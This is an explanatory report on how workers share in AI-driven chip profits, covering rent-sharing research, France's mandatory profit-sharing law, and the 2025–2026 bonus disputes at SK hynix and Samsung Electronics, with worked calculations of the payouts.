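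Unlike a firm with 17 employees, a large memory maker can train replacements in bulk, and no single technician is likely to matter as much as an early employee of a young company. But its workers may be able to strike together. Skills that are useful mainly at a worker's current employer probably matter at both kinds of firm. Kline and colleagues cite a Portuguese study by Garin and Silvério that used exchange-rate shocks as its instrument and found an elasticity of 0.15 overall but 0.28 in industries where few people left their jobs.

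Junior workers also did worse at firms exposed to AI, where starting pay fell most for junior roles and was flat or rising for senior ones, according to IESE Business School research reported by Fortune (2026). These firms were not chipmakers sharing a windfall, but the pattern is another reason to ask who receives a pay increase as well as how large it is on average.

### How a small elasticity becomes a large share

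The elasticity and the pass-through share are linked by a simple formula:

pass-through share = elasticity × (pay per worker ÷ profit per worker)

The patent study shows how much the choice between an elasticity and a dollar measure can matter. At firms with valuable applications, pay averaged $57,000 per worker, and profit before interest, tax and depreciation averaged about $9,100. Approval added another $9,100 of profit and $3,650 of pay per worker, so workers gained 40 cents for every dollar that owners gained. Yet profit rose by 100 percent and pay by only 6.4 percent, an elasticity of about 0.064. The elasticity is small because pay was more than six times profit to begin with. Multiplying it by that ratio gives the dollar measure: 0.064 × (57,000 ÷ 9,100) = 0.40.

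The 40 cents and the earlier 29 cents are also consistent. Owners' profit is what remains after the raise, so $3,650 is 40 percent of what the owners gained but 29 percent of what workers and owners gained together. Comparing a bonus with these estimates therefore depends on whether "profit" is measured before or after workers are paid their part.

At a hypothetical chipmaker with pay of $100,000 and profit of $500,000 per worker, the same elasticity of 0.064 would give workers only 1.3 cents of each extra dollar of profit. If profit doubled, pay would rise by about $6,400. If workers instead gained 40 cents for every dollar the owners gained, the same doubling would raise their pay by $200,000. Both forecasts are based on the same evidence, but the second is more than 30 times the first.

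Kline and colleagues trust their pass-through shares more than their elasticities, because an elasticity also requires an accurate measure of starting profit, which is difficult to get at small firms. The $200,000 forecast is still uncertain, because they measured gains of several thousand dollars per worker, and their data don't show whether a firm would share at the same rate when the gain is more than 50 times larger. If a firm raises pay to avoid replacing people, the raise should stop growing once it is large enough to keep them. A profit-linked bonus can keep growing, because a contract that gives workers a tenth of operating profit, measured before the bonus, entitles them to that share even when the payments are much larger than the firm needs to retain its staff.

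### Whether workers now get less

Older estimates could overstate what workers will receive from the AI boom if firms now share less with them. *The Decline in Rent Sharing* (Bell, Bukowski and Machin, 2024) followed the 300 largest listed British companies over 35 years, using the unusual rise in a company's share price after it patented something as an instrument for its rents. Pay still responded to a company's rents after 2000, but significantly less than in the 1980s and 1990s. Industry data from the United States and Europe also suggested a decline.

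The fall was larger at companies with more market power. That is discouraging for workers in the memory industry, which has three main suppliers, although none of this evidence is specific to that industry. In a summary of the research, Bell and his coauthors listed weaker unions, new technology and greater job mobility as possible reasons for workers' weaker bargaining position.

Stansbury and Summers (2020) argued in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* that workers across the American economy had lost power because of the decline of private-sector unions, a lower inflation-adjusted minimum wage, pressure from activist shareholders and more ruthless management. In data on individuals, industries and states, weaker worker power went together with lower wages, higher profit shares and a lower unemployment rate at which inflation starts to accelerate.

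The main rival explanation is that companies have gained monopoly power and charge higher prices relative to their costs, which would also raise profits and reduce workers' share of income. Stansbury and Summers accept that this played some role but doubt that it was the main cause, because average unemployment and inflation both fell. More monopoly power should raise prices and reduce output and hiring. When workers have less bargaining power, unemployment can fall without setting off large wage and price increases.

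Labor's share of output can't settle this dispute, because it can fall even when workers' bargaining power hasn't changed. Scheid (2026) reports that the American share fell from an average of 62.4 percent in the 1980s to 54.1 percent in 2026, the lowest since the government began tracking it after the Second World War. But labor's share also fell in the earlier bargaining example, where workers always received a fifth of the surplus. When value added doubled, pay rose by only 75 percent, so the share fell from 27 to 23 percent.

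The British study is more useful here than national statistics because it measured how much pay changed when rents did. Its finding about market power also suggests that the two explanations are connected, because companies with few competitors may earn more rent and share less of it.

*The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (2026), a reply from the American technology think tank ITIF, disputes that a falling labor share is evidence of corporate power. ITIF notes that part of the growth in non-wage income went to the government as taxes on production and imports, and that companies don't distribute all their profits to shareholders. The tax point is a fair correction to a simple division of national income between workers and companies. The second point is weaker, because money that a company keeps still belongs to its owners. Neither point contradicts the evidence that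 British companies pass on less of their rents than they used to.

### Compulsory profit sharing in France

France has not left the sharing of profits to bargaining. In 1967 President Charles de Gaulle signed an order requiring every firm with more than 100 employees to share part of its profit with them. French companies were investing heavily to prepare for competition in the European common market, and had held down wages to pay for it. The government wanted workers to benefit from that investment without draining the companies of cash. The formula has not changed since:

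workers' pool = ½ × (wage bill ÷ value added) × (net income − 5% of book equity)

Lawmakers regarded 5 percent as a fair return on book equity, the shareholders' capital recorded in the accounts. If a firm's net income is below that return, it owes workers nothing. Consider a firm with equity of 100, net income of 12 and a wage bill equal to 52 percent of value added. Its excess profit is 12 − 5 = 7, and workers receive 26 percent of that (half the wage share), or 1.8. At the 1990 corporate tax rate of 37 percent, this payment was roughly 9.5 percent of profit before tax.

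The formula would give workers a smaller share of excess profit in a chip boom. If soaring prices pushed the wage bill down to 10 percent of value added, workers would receive only 5 percent. The law also caps each person's annual payment. In 1990 the cap was 63 percent of the average private-sector wage, and firms had to hold any excess for later years. In 2019 about 5.3 million workers received an average of €1,499 (about $1,700), or 3.8 percent of their pay.

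Nimier-David, Sraer and Thesmar (2023), in *The Effects of Mandatory Profit-Sharing on Workers and Firms*, studied what happened when France lowered the threshold to 50 employees, starting in 1991. They compared firms that had 55 to 85 employees just before the change with smaller firms that remained exempt and larger firms that already had to share. Both comparisons were useful because France entered a recession in 1992, and small and large firms might have responded differently. The data covered 11,374 firms between 1985 and 1997.

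Firms that had to share profits did not cut total wages to cover the cost. Workers' pay, including profit sharing, rose by 1.8 percentage points of value added, while owners' profit fell by 1.4 points and corporate tax by 0.4 points. Owners therefore bore about 77 percent of the cost. The state bore the rest because firms could deduct the payments from taxable profit.

Using the change in the law as an instrument, the researchers found that profit sharing had no effect on ordinary wages. In a simple correlation, firms with profit sharing spent about 5 percentage points less of their value added on ordinary wages. This gap does not show that they replaced wages with bonuses, because a firm in an unusually good year is both more likely to have profit to share and likely to have a low wage bill relative to value added.

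The average worker's total pay rose by about 3.5 percent, but the gain went to blue-collar workers, clerks, technicians and supervisors. Managers and engineers also received profit sharing, but their base pay fell enough to cancel it out. Nimier-David and colleagues suggest that the minimum wage and collective agreements prevented employers from cutting lower-paid workers' base pay in the same way. This is almost the reverse of the American patent study, where the highest-paid employees gained and most others did not. A profit-sharing rule that applies to everyone can benefit workers with little bargaining power, but only if employers can't offset it by lowering wages.

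Some other institutions meant to strengthen workers have had less effect on pay. Nimier-David and colleagues cite DiNardo and Lee, who found small and insignificant wage effects from unionization in the United States, and Jäger and coauthors, who found none from giving German workers seats on company boards. These results complicate the argument that weaker unions explain lower rent sharing, though they may be less relevant to a union that can stop production during a shortage.

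Nimier-David and colleagues found no productivity gain from the French law requiring firms to share profits with workers, though its supporters had hoped for one. On one measure, they could rule out a gain of more than about a quarter of one percent. Workers did not take fewer sick days or work more overtime. Voluntary plans may motivate people more than a legal requirement does, but these results don't support the claim that profit sharing pays for itself.

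Before the reform, many firms avoided the rule by staying just below its threshold, so there were 22 percent more firms with 95 to 99 employees than there would otherwise have been. This excess disappeared when the threshold moved. The researchers estimate that the old rule reduced employment at affected firms by up to 1.7 percent. Many firms already stayed below 50 employees because of other regulations, and the reform made firms near that size more likely to do so. The researchers found no sign that firms hid profits, perhaps because workers had a reason to check the accounts.

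The estimated effects on investment were small, mostly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 5 percent deduction helps explain this, because a project that earns 5 percent or less leaves no profit to share. Investors needed a return of around 12.8 percent on equity, so the deduction exempted only part of their normal return. But equity financed only 17 percent of the typical affected firm's assets, and the law raised the yearly cost of using capital by an estimated 0.43 percentage points, from a base of 22 percent.

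Peru requires firms to share a portion of their entire after-tax profit, with no deduction for a normal return. Nimier-David and colleagues cite a study by Tolentino that found larger falls in investment and productivity there. The broader base may be part of the reason. Other regulations may also have contributed, because Peruvian firms were already clustering below the law's 20-employee threshold before it took effect. A bonus based on operating profit also makes no deduction for a normal return.

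## SK hynix and the bonus worth a tenth of operating profit

Under an agreement of September 2025, SK hynix puts a tenth of each year's operating profit into a bonus pool for employees, with no limit on what one person can receive. The agreement was meant to last ten years, but within a year the two sides were arguing again, about whether employees should receive cash or SK hynix shares.

### How the cap came off

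SK hynix had been setting aside 10 percent of operating profit for its yearly profit-sharing bonus since 2021, before the agreement, according to The Asia Business Daily. But nobody could receive more than 1,000 percent of base pay, or half a year's salary.

A cap like this makes no difference in a poor year. Suppose the average salary is 100 million won (about $75,000) and 35,000 people share the pool. The cap is then 50 million won per person, or 1.75 trillion won in total, so it takes effect only once operating profit passes 17.5 trillion won. Operating profit in 2025 was about 47 trillion won.

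The union opened the 2025 talks in May by demanding an end to the cap and a wage increase of 8.25 percent. In June management reportedly offered to raise the cap to 1,700 percent and to give employees any money left in the pool later, through savings or pension schemes rather than as a bonus. Eleven rounds of talks failed, and the union held the first all-out rally in the company's history, according to The Asia Business Daily's *10% of Operating Profit Allocated to Performance Bonuses*. On September 1 management gave up the cap. The deal also raised wages by 6 percent, and union delegates approved it with a record 95.4 percent in favor, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Union Delegates Approve Agreement on the 4th, Signing Ceremony on the 5th*.

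SK hynix said that the agreement set a "clear and transparent standard" and would end an annual controversy. The company came close to admitting that staff had found the old bonus hard to follow. Under the new rule, anyone with the company's quarterly results can estimate the bonus pool.

The company was to pay 80 percent of each bonus in cash early in the following year, and 10 percent in each of the two years after that. Tom's Hardware's *Every SK hynix employee could receive $477,000 bonuses this year* (2026) puts the average bonus of February 2026 at about 140 million won (roughly $95,000). A tenth of 47 trillion won, split among about 33,000 employees, is 143 million won, so the reported average seems to include the deferred part. If so, employees received an average of about 112 million won each in February.

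### The sum behind 700 million won

During 2026, Korean newspapers began to quote a bonus of 700 million won per employee. *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages* (Nam, 2026) gives the calculation. Forecasts put operating profit for the year at 250 trillion won ($179 billion). A tenth of that is 25 trillion won, or 714 million won (about $511,000) for each of about 35,000 employees.

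SK hynix has since reported profits of 37.6 trillion won for the first quarter and 60.5 trillion won for the second (권, 2026, *삼성 107조 이어 SK하이닉스도 '역대 최대'…3분기 영업익 77조 전망*), and 83.3 trillion won for the third (SK hynix, 2026). The table repeats the calculation with these figures, keeping the number of employees at 35,000.

| Basis | Operating profit (trillion won) | Pool (trillion won) | Average bonus (million won) |
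|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for 2026, as widely quoted | 250 | 25 | 714 |
| Reported, January to September 2026 | 181.5 | 18.1 | 519 |
| Reported, plus October forecast for the last quarter | 268.8 | 26.9 | 768 |
| Macquarie's forecast for 2027 | 447 | 44.7 | 1,277 |

By the end of September, employees had earned nearly three quarters of the widely reported 700 million won. 凤凰网's *SK海力士单季人均2.3亿韩元！存储双雄奖金发疯了* (2026) gives slightly different estimates of 502 million won through September and 785 million won for the year. Dividing by a workforce of about 36,000 would explain the first estimate, and the second implies a stronger final quarter than analysts expected in October.

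These sums are all a tenth of reported profit, which is calculated after deducting the bonus. If the contract instead sets the bonus at a tenth of profit before that deduction, the pool would be a ninth of reported profit. That would be 20.2 trillion won through September, or 576 million won per employee.

The averages are also before tax, and payments depend on job grade and individual performance. Employees can earn a separate productivity incentive of up to 150 percent of monthly base pay every six months.

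The bonus is an unremarkable share of profit, about a third of the rate Kline and colleagues found in their patent study. Each employee's bonus is enormous because a profit of 250 trillion won is about 7 billion won ($5 million) per employee.

### Twenty-five votes

Management began the 2026 wage talks in June and proposed paying up to 70 percent of the bonus in treasury shares (shares a company has bought back from investors). It also wanted to stop employees from selling the shares for a time, according to 박 (2026) in *SK하이닉스, 성과급 40%는 주식으로…기본급 6.3%↑*.

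The unions objected that the value of their members' pay would rise and fall with the share price. The shares fell from a peak close of 2.919 million won on June 22 to 1.5 million won by August 19. The unions also said management was rewriting a ten-year agreement after one year. On August 13 the three unions in the talks threatened collective action and demanded a decision from Chey Tae-won, chairman of the parent SK Group. On the same day, employees founded a fourth union whose first priority was to keep the whole bonus in cash. It had more than 3,300 members a week later.

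The two sides reached a tentative deal on August 20. SK hynix had dropped the sales ban and reduced the share portion to 60 percent. The technicians' and office workers' union, with about 2,000 members, approved the deal with 66 percent in favor (권 and 황, 2026, *SK하이닉스 임단협, 기술사무직 66% 가결…전임직은 25표 차 부결*). But the two production workers' unions, with 16,083 members, rejected it on August 25 by 7,535 votes to 7,510.

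| | September 2025 | August 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash, paid at once | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Shares, paid in the same year | none | 40% | 30% |
| Deferred over two years | 20%, cash | 20%, shares | 20%, shares |
| Vote | 95.4% for (delegates) | 49.9% for (production workers) | 57.1% for (production workers) |

On September 2 Kwak Noh-jung, the chief executive, told staff at a meeting that the bonus would remain a tenth of operating profit, and that the company would pay in cash if shareholders refused to approve the share payments (박 (2026), in *[단독] SK하이닉스 곽노정 "성과급 10% 약속…주총 부결돼도 현금 지급*). A week later negotiators agreed to pay the bonus half in cash and half in shares, and on September 16 the production workers approved the revised deal by 8,731 votes to 6,566. The office workers expect the same terms.

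SK hynix credits the result to some 60 briefings at which it explained the plan, according to *SK하이닉스 "60여 차례 설명회 끝 타결…함께 머리 맞대고 헤쳐 나갈 것* (권, 2026). Money may have helped too. The company promised that if employees voted yes, it would immediately pay the deferred fifth of their 2025 bonus, with 4.5 percent annual interest, instead of paying it in 2027 and 2028. This was about 28 million won for the average employee.

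Despite the extra 10 percentage points of cash, the September deal may let employees take less cash in the first year than the August deal would have. The August deal let them take up to 80 percent of the 2026 bonus in cash. *SK Hanik Management and Labor Agree to Lower the Ratio* (Kim, 2026) describes the September version as a choice of 50 to 100 percent in shares and doesn't mention an exception for 2026. If the exception lapsed, an employee with a 700 million won bonus can take at most 350 million won in cash under the deal the unions approved, compared with 560 million won under the one they rejected. In later years, the September version is better for anyone who prefers cash.

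### How the price guarantee works

Under the guarantee in the August deal, SK hynix calculates the number of shares using the lowest of the closing prices on the day it announces its annual results in January, the day it pays the cash bonus in February and the day it delivers the shares in April. If the shares are still worth less than the promised amount at the close of the first day, the company pays the difference in cash. Under the September version, the company measures the shortfall on the first day that employees can sell, and pays any tax on the compensation.

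Suppose an employee has a 700 million won bonus, with 210 million won of it due in shares in April. SK hynix closes at 2 million won in January, 1.75 million won in February and 1.5 million won in April. The April price is the lowest, so she receives 140 shares, worth 210 million won. If the stock closes at 1.4 million won on the first day she can sell, her shares are worth 196 million won, and the company gives her another 14 million won.

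If the price instead rises from 1.5 million won in January to 2 million won in April, the January price is the lowest, so she again receives 140 shares. They are now worth 280 million won, a third more than the company promised her.

An employee who immediately sells the shares from this part of the bonus has little reason to fear a fall in their price. She can't end the first day with less than the promised amount, and she may have much more. An investor would have to pay for such a guarantee. If she keeps the shares, she takes on the ordinary risk of owning them from then on.

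For the deferred fifth, the August deal let employees fix in advance either the number of shares they would get or the shares' value in won, according to 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 성과급 60% 자사주로…24일 조합원 찬반투표 '촉각'*. Suppose one deferred installment is 70 million won and the share price is 1.75 million won. An employee who fixes the number will get 40 shares, worth 35 million won if the price halves and 140 million won if it doubles. One who fixes the amount will get 70 million won's worth of shares either way, 80 shares if the price halves and 20 if it doubles. So by fixing the amount, an employee can avoid most of the price risk on this part of the bonus too.

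### What each side gains from shares

Paying staff in shares costs SK hynix about as much cash as a cash bonus would, because it has to buy the shares first. The money goes to the investors who sell them. 박 (2026) reports in *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'* that the board approved share purchases of 20 trillion won in October, half of them for staff pay.

The company's stated reason is that employees who own shares will care about its long-term growth and have the same interests as its shareholders. Management's first proposal would have served that purpose better. Employees can now sell the April shares almost immediately, and the cautious ones probably will. The deferred part gives employees a longer stake in the share price only if they fix the number of shares. Deferral was already part of the all-cash scheme, so it adds no new reason to stay.

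Paying the bonus in shares may also make it easier to defend in public. Nam reports that some people outside the company complained of "relative deprivation", and that others asked whether shareholders were getting enough. Employees who keep their shares become shareholders too, though the bonus is just as large.

Employees get the guarantee and can profit if the share price rises, and those who are confident in the company can take the entire bonus in shares. For most people, taking it all in shares would be a poor way to manage savings, because an SK hynix worker's job and next bonus already depend on the memory market. A slump that wiped out the bonus would probably lower the share price too. Those who need cash, for example to buy a house, would also have to wait until April and then sell.

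No guarantee addresses the other complaint, that management reopened a ten-year promise after a year. The pool will remain a tenth of operating profit until 2034, according to *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash* (Nam, 2026). But staff have now seen that a promise about the percentage doesn't protect the other terms of the bonus. More than 40 percent of the production workers who voted opposed even the improved version. *SK하이닉스 'N% 성과급' 미완의 수정···노사 '불편한 합의'* (강, 2026) judged that neither side had fully won, since management had wanted more shares and the unions had wanted none.

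### The bonus in a slump

The bonus pool falls with operating profit, so critics are mostly wrong that its size will strain SK hynix when the memory market turns, a concern 凤凰网 also raises. With the 2022 operating profit of 7.0 trillion won, the present formula would give 35,000 employees about 20 million won each. In 2023, when the company lost 7.7 trillion won, it would have given them nothing. Ordinary wages are much harder to cut. The raises of 6 percent in 2025 and 6.3 percent in 2026 together increase wages by 12.7 percent, and the company has to pay them in bad years too.

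The objection is stronger when it concerns timing, because SK hynix pays for a good year after the year has ended. If it earned 250 trillion won in 2026 and nothing in the following years, it would still owe 20 trillion won in early 2027 and 2.5 trillion won in each of 2028 and 2029. That would be a serious problem for a company that had already spent the money on new plants. SK hynix had 98.7 trillion won more cash than debt at the end of September 2026, so for now it could pay without difficulty.

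Paying deferred bonuses in shares changes this risk a little. If an employee fixes the number of shares, SK hynix can buy them during the boom and has nothing more to pay in the slump. If the employee fixes the amount of money instead, the company needs twice as many shares when the share price halves.

A second weakness, as with the hypothetical five-year plant, is that employees return nothing after a loss. SK hynix lost about 0.7 trillion won over 2022 and 2023 combined, yet an uncapped bonus of a tenth of the 2022 profit would have given staff 0.7 trillion won. But these amounts are small compared with those of the present boom. If employees had to refund a tenth of a loss like that of 2023, they would return 0.77 trillion won, about 3 percent of the bonus pool expected for 2026.

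SK hynix presents a clause in the 2026 agreement as proof that employees will share the bad years too. In a year with a loss, the company may defer up to 3 percent of wages and pay them in a lump sum once business recovers. It had already deferred some wages in the 2023 slump, according to The Investor. With 35,000 employees earning an average of 100 million won, a 3 percent deferral would come to about 105 billion won ($79 million), or 1.4 percent of the 2023 loss. The company must repay that money, so the clause gives it a small loan but does not reduce labor costs. *SK Hanik, with '700 Million Performance Bonuses,' Agrees to Pay 60%* (Cho and Song, 2026) reports that management must first agree with the unions on how to handle the crisis, including how to protect jobs. In a real slump, that condition could be worth more to employees than the loan is to the company.

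## The Samsung Electronics bonus dispute of 2026

Samsung Electronics makes phones, televisions and appliances as well as chips, so its unions, unlike SK hynix's, faced the question of whether workers should share in the whole company's profit or only their own division's. In May 2026 Samsung avoided an 18-day strike by promising chip workers about 12 percent of operating profit. Each phone and appliance worker got shares worth about 6 million won ($4,500), and the company's unions have been in conflict with one another since.

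### How SK hynix's deal reached Samsung

Samsung capped yearly bonuses at half of an employee's base salary. Turki (2026) reported in *Samsung workers rally, call for larger share of AI profits* that, according to the unions, a chip worker earning 76 million won would get a bonus of 38 million won for 2025. That was less than a third of what someone in a similar job would get at SK hynix, which had just removed its own cap.

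The Samsung Electronics Labor Union (SELU) grew from about 6,300 members in September 2025, the month of the SK hynix agreement, to more than 76,000 in April 2026, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026). Its members then made up about 59 percent of Samsung's employees in South Korea. Samsung had long resisted unions, and its workers did not strike until 2024.

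SELU demanded 15 percent of operating profit for bonuses, with no cap on individual payouts. Samsung refused to remove the cap but offered its memory workers enough extra money to earn more than competitors' staff in 2026. The extra money was a one-time payment, so for memory workers much of the remaining dispute was about bonuses in later years. About 40,000 workers rallied at the Pyeongtaek chip plant on April 23, and the unions planned an 18-day strike from May 21.

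### What a strike would have cost

The unions said stopping production could cost Samsung more than 1 trillion won ($750 million) a day, or over 18 trillion won for the whole strike. The chip division's operating profit in the second quarter was 89.2 trillion won, or 0.98 trillion won a day, so the unions' estimate of the daily loss was about equal to the division's entire daily profit.

That figure is probably too high for the immediate loss, because Samsung could have sold chips from stock and some employees would have kept working. But Samsung couldn't have made up the lost output later. Samsung officials also warned that even a short disruption could damage customers' trust for years, which the daily figure doesn't account for.

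Even by the unions' estimate, one 18-day strike would have cost less than half of what the chip bonuses are likely to cost for 2026 alone, so a single strike is a weak explanation for a ten-year concession. Samsung also had to consider further strikes, lost orders and the departure of its engineers. SELU's leader, Choi Seung-ho, said that more than 200 members had moved to SK hynix within three or four months. Job offers from competitors raise the outside wage in the bargaining formula, and a company has to respond to them whether or not its workers can strike.

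The government tried hard to prevent the strike. Mediation at the national labor commission failed early on May 13, as did an attempt by the head of a regional labor office. The labor minister, Kim Younghoon, then joined the talks himself, which JURIST calls highly unusual in a dispute at one company. The two sides signed a tentative agreement on the night of May 20, about eight hours before the strike deadline.

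### The agreement of May 27

Nearly 74 percent of more than 62,000 union members approved the deal (Sobhan, 2026, *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*). It covers about 78,000 chip employees.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Wages | Average raise of 6.2 percent |
| New chip bonus | 10.5 percent of the chip division's operating profit, with no individual cap |
| Existing bonus | Continues in cash, worth about 1.5 percent of operating profit |
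| Duration | 2026 to 2035, subject to profit targets |
| Form of the new bonus | Samsung shares, after tax |
| Limits on selling | One third of the shares free at once, one third after a year, one third after two years |
| Division of the new pool | 40 percent across the whole chip division, 60 percent among its business units by performance |
| Shared chip departments | 70 percent of the memory unit's rate |
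| Phone, television and appliance staff | Samsung shares worth about 6 million won each |

The May text based the new bonus on "business performance" without defining it, as fnnews noted in *Bonus Package That Surpasses Hynix's" Reflects Sense of Crisis* (2026). Samsung's detailed rules, issued in October, refer to operating profit, according to 박 and 권's *삼성전자 반도체 특별성과급, 내년 주총 후 지급…3월 말~4월 초* (2026). This leaves less room for argument about 2026, although the accounting definition of operating profit changes in 2027.

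The profit targets give Samsung more protection in a slump than SK hynix's formula, which has no minimum. But with a target, a small difference in profit can decide whether workers get the new bonus at all. Suppose the target were 100 trillion won and the pool were 10.5 percent of all profit once the division reached it. A profit of 99 trillion won would produce no new bonus, while 101 trillion won would produce a pool of 10.6 trillion. In a year that close to the target, workers and managers would both care a great deal about which costs were recorded before December 31.

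The limits on selling are meant to keep people at the company and give them a stake in its future. Samsung will base the number of shares on their price on the day it delivers them, in late March or early April 2027. Employees therefore bear the risk that the price will fall before they can sell the two thirds of their shares that are restricted.

Shareholders still have to approve the plan, because a March 2026 revision of company law requires their consent before a company can pay staff in treasury shares. Samsung will ask for it at its annual meeting in March 2027. 메트로신문's *삼성전자 'N% 성과급', 내년 주총서 운명 갈린다…부결 땐 직원 빈손될 수도* (2026) points out that Samsung will need this approval every year. Unlike SK hynix's plan, Samsung's October rules don't provide for cash if shareholders refuse. Still, 박 (2026), in *삼성 반도체 성과급, 이제 '주총' 관문 통과해야*, sees no particular sign that shareholders will vote the plan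 down.

### Why estimates of the payout differ

News reports have put the bonus at $370,000, at up to 600 million won and at 750 million won. These figures describe different groups of people at different times and are fairly consistent.

The $370,000 that Sobhan reports is best read as an average for the whole chip division, with both bonuses included. The division's operating profit for the first nine months of 2026 was 249.4 trillion won. If the last quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 356 trillion won ($268 billion). The new pool would then be 37.4 trillion won and the existing bonus about 5.3 trillion won. The combined 42.7 trillion won would average 548 million won for each of the 78,000 chip employees. That is close to $370,000 at the May 2026 exchange rate of nearly 1,500 won to the dollar.

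The 600 million won figure common in reports from May to August was an estimate for memory workers, who get more than the average. SELU raised it to 750 million won in October. That estimate covers only the new bonus for a memory worker with a salary of a little over 80 million won, and assumes that Samsung as a whole earns about 370 trillion won.

The average Samsung chip worker will probably get a smaller bonus than the average SK hynix employee, even though Samsung's rate is 12 percent and SK hynix's is 10 percent. SK hynix has far fewer employees, and its forecast profit for 2026 is about 7.7 billion won per person, compared with 4.6 billion won at Samsung's chip division. The gap is much smaller for Samsung's memory workers, who SELU estimates will get 750 million won, close to the 768 million won that the average SK hynix employee can expect. By splitting the pool this way, Samsung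 roughly matches SK hynix's pay for the workers SK hynix is most likely to hire.

### Three workers

The table compares the new chip bonus for a memory engineer, a worker in the foundry business (which makes chips to other companies' designs) and a worker in the phone business, each with a salary of a little over 80 million won. It uses SELU's estimates and leaves out ordinary bonuses. Samsung will withhold tax on the chip bonus at 49.5 percent, the top rate including local tax, according to *삼성전자 반도체 특별성과급 내년 3월말께 지급…세금 49.5%* (김, 2026).

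| | Before tax (million won) | Shares after withholding (million won) | Can sell at once (million won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory engineer | 750 | 379 | 126 |
| Foundry worker | 240 | 121 | 40 |
| Phone worker | 6 | Depends on tax | Depends on terms |

The top rate normally applies only to income above 1 billion won a year, so the two chip workers should eventually get some of the withheld tax back.

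The price risk can be large. Suppose the memory engineer sells a third of her shares on the first day for 126 million won, and the price then halves and stays there until she can sell the rest. Her remaining shares bring in another 126 million won instead of 253 million, although Samsung has calculated her tax on the full 750 million won.

Foundry workers get a large bonus even though the foundry business loses money, because two fifths of the new pool goes to the whole chip division regardless of each unit's results. With a chip profit of 356 trillion won, that part is 15 trillion won, or about 192 million won per person. SELU's estimate of 240 million won is a quarter higher, perhaps because SELU assumes a different number of eligible employees or the bonus rises with salary. The other three fifths depends on each unit's performance and goes mainly to memory.

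The phone worker gets less than 1 percent of what the memory engineer gets. Samsung lets chip workers donate up to 1 percent of the new bonus. If the memory engineer donated the maximum, she would give 7.5 million won, which is more than the phone worker's share grant.

### The case for paying by division

In its defense, Samsung says rewards should follow business results. The device division, which makes phones, televisions and appliances, had an operating profit of 2.1 trillion won in the first half of 2026, down from 8 trillion won a year earlier. The chip division made 142.9 trillion won. *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks* (Lee, 2026) reports that Roh Tae-moon, head of the device division, repeated the principle to employees in August. Samsung also told the device workers' union that the 2026 agreement was final and that the company had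 to honor it.

SELU also defends the separation. It says the two divisions have had separate finances and management since 2009, and that all three unions in the joint talks moved toward accepting separate bonus funds in February 2026 (황, 2026, *삼성전자 초기업노조 "내년 공동교섭단 없다"⋯DX에 분리교섭 제안*).

Device workers answer that the divisions are less separate than they look. The National Samsung Electronics Union, which has had members in both divisions, argues that profits from phones and appliances once paid for investment in chips. The chip division's heavy loss in 2023 supports this, because a standalone chip company would have had to cover that loss from savings or debt. This history weakens the claim that each division earned its results alone, but it doesn't give device workers a right to today's profit, because strictly speaking the money belonged to Samsung and its shareholders.

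They also complain about the price of memory, which the device division buys from the chip division. The shortage that raises the chip division's profit therefore reduces the device division's. If the phone business has to pay 1 trillion won more for the same chips, Samsung as a whole earns no more, but the chip division's profit rises by 1 trillion won and its new bonus pool by 105 billion won. Samsung could reply that other customers would have paid the higher price, and that charging the phone business less would be a hidden subsidy. That is a good reason to use the market price when measuring each business's profit, but a weaker reason to base bonuses on that profit, since phone workers have no influence over the price of memory.

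The foundry worker's 240 million won is harder for the company to defend. If bonuses followed results, a loss-making chip business would not pay 40 times as much as a profitable device division. Retention explains the pattern better. Foundry workers have skills that other chipmakers want, and SELU says many would like to leave. They also belonged to the group whose strike could have stopped chip production. Kline and colleagues similarly found that at American firms with valuable patents, the gains went to people who were hard to replace. Samsung's agreement seems to reward outside offers and the power to strike at least as much as performance.

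Kim Dae-jong, a business professor at Sejong University quoted by Lee, wants Samsung to integrate pay across the divisions in the long run. He argues that employees can end up in either division regardless of their training, and that they may find unequal treatment more frustrating than low pay. Under one possible formula, Samsung would divide the same 42.7 trillion won equally among all its roughly 129,000 employees, giving each about 331 million won. The average chip worker would get 217 million won less, and memory workers would lose even more, which would give them a stronger reason to move to SK hynix.

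### Members leave, and the courts get involved

SELU lost many members because of the agreement. *삼성전자 초기업노조 결국 '과반' 지위 잃어…2·3 노조는 세불리기* (김, 2026) reports that its membership fell from more than 76,000 during the talks to 58,270 by June 4. This was below 64,440, half of Samsung's workforce, so SELU lost its status as the majority union. Departures had sped up after the tentative agreement of May 20. The remaining members were mostly satisfied, and Choi won 87.5 percent of the votes in a June confidence ballot. In September SELU restricted membership to chip workers.

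Many device workers joined the Samsung Electronics Company Union, which became the second-largest union. By mid-July it had 28,569 members, about 55 percent of the device division, as Nam (2026) reported in *Feud deepens between Samsung's device, chip divisions over incentives*. The National Union set up a memorial altar at the Suwon plant to mourn the device division, which it said management had abandoned.

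The device union had already tried to stop the agreement in court. On June 23 the Suwon District Court announced that it had rejected the request, according to *법원, 삼성전자 DX노조 '임금협약 효력정지' 가처분 기각* (권, 2026). The court saw no point in suspending the tentative agreement, because a final one had replaced it. It also found that the device union had left the joint bargaining team, and so could hardly claim the rights of a participating union in the ratification vote.

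In August the device union complained to a regional labor commission that SELU had failed in its legal duty to represent all the unions fairly (강, 2026, *삼성 DX노조, 끝난 임금협상 뒤집을 카드 꺼냈다*). A finding of discrimination could lead to corrections or new talks. The complaint concerns the treatment of device workers more directly than the court case, which dealt mainly with the device union's part in the vote.

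The device union also demanded 1,000 Samsung shares for each device employee. Lee puts the cost at more than 12 trillion won ($8.7 billion), or about 232 million won for each of the division's 51,700 employees. The total is nearly six times the device division's profit for the first half of the year, so the money would have to come mainly from chip profits. The amount per person is almost the same as SELU expects foundry workers to receive, so the device union was in effect asking Samsung to treat its members like chip workers outside the memory business.

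Samsung rejected the demand, citing the device division's weak results, but proposed a joint task force on morale and the 2027 talks (박, 2026, *삼성전자, DX 사기 진작 TF 만든다…내년 임금협상·보상 논의*). The union wanted decision-makers to join these meetings. In September it began protesting near the home of Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong.

### The fight over who bargains in 2027

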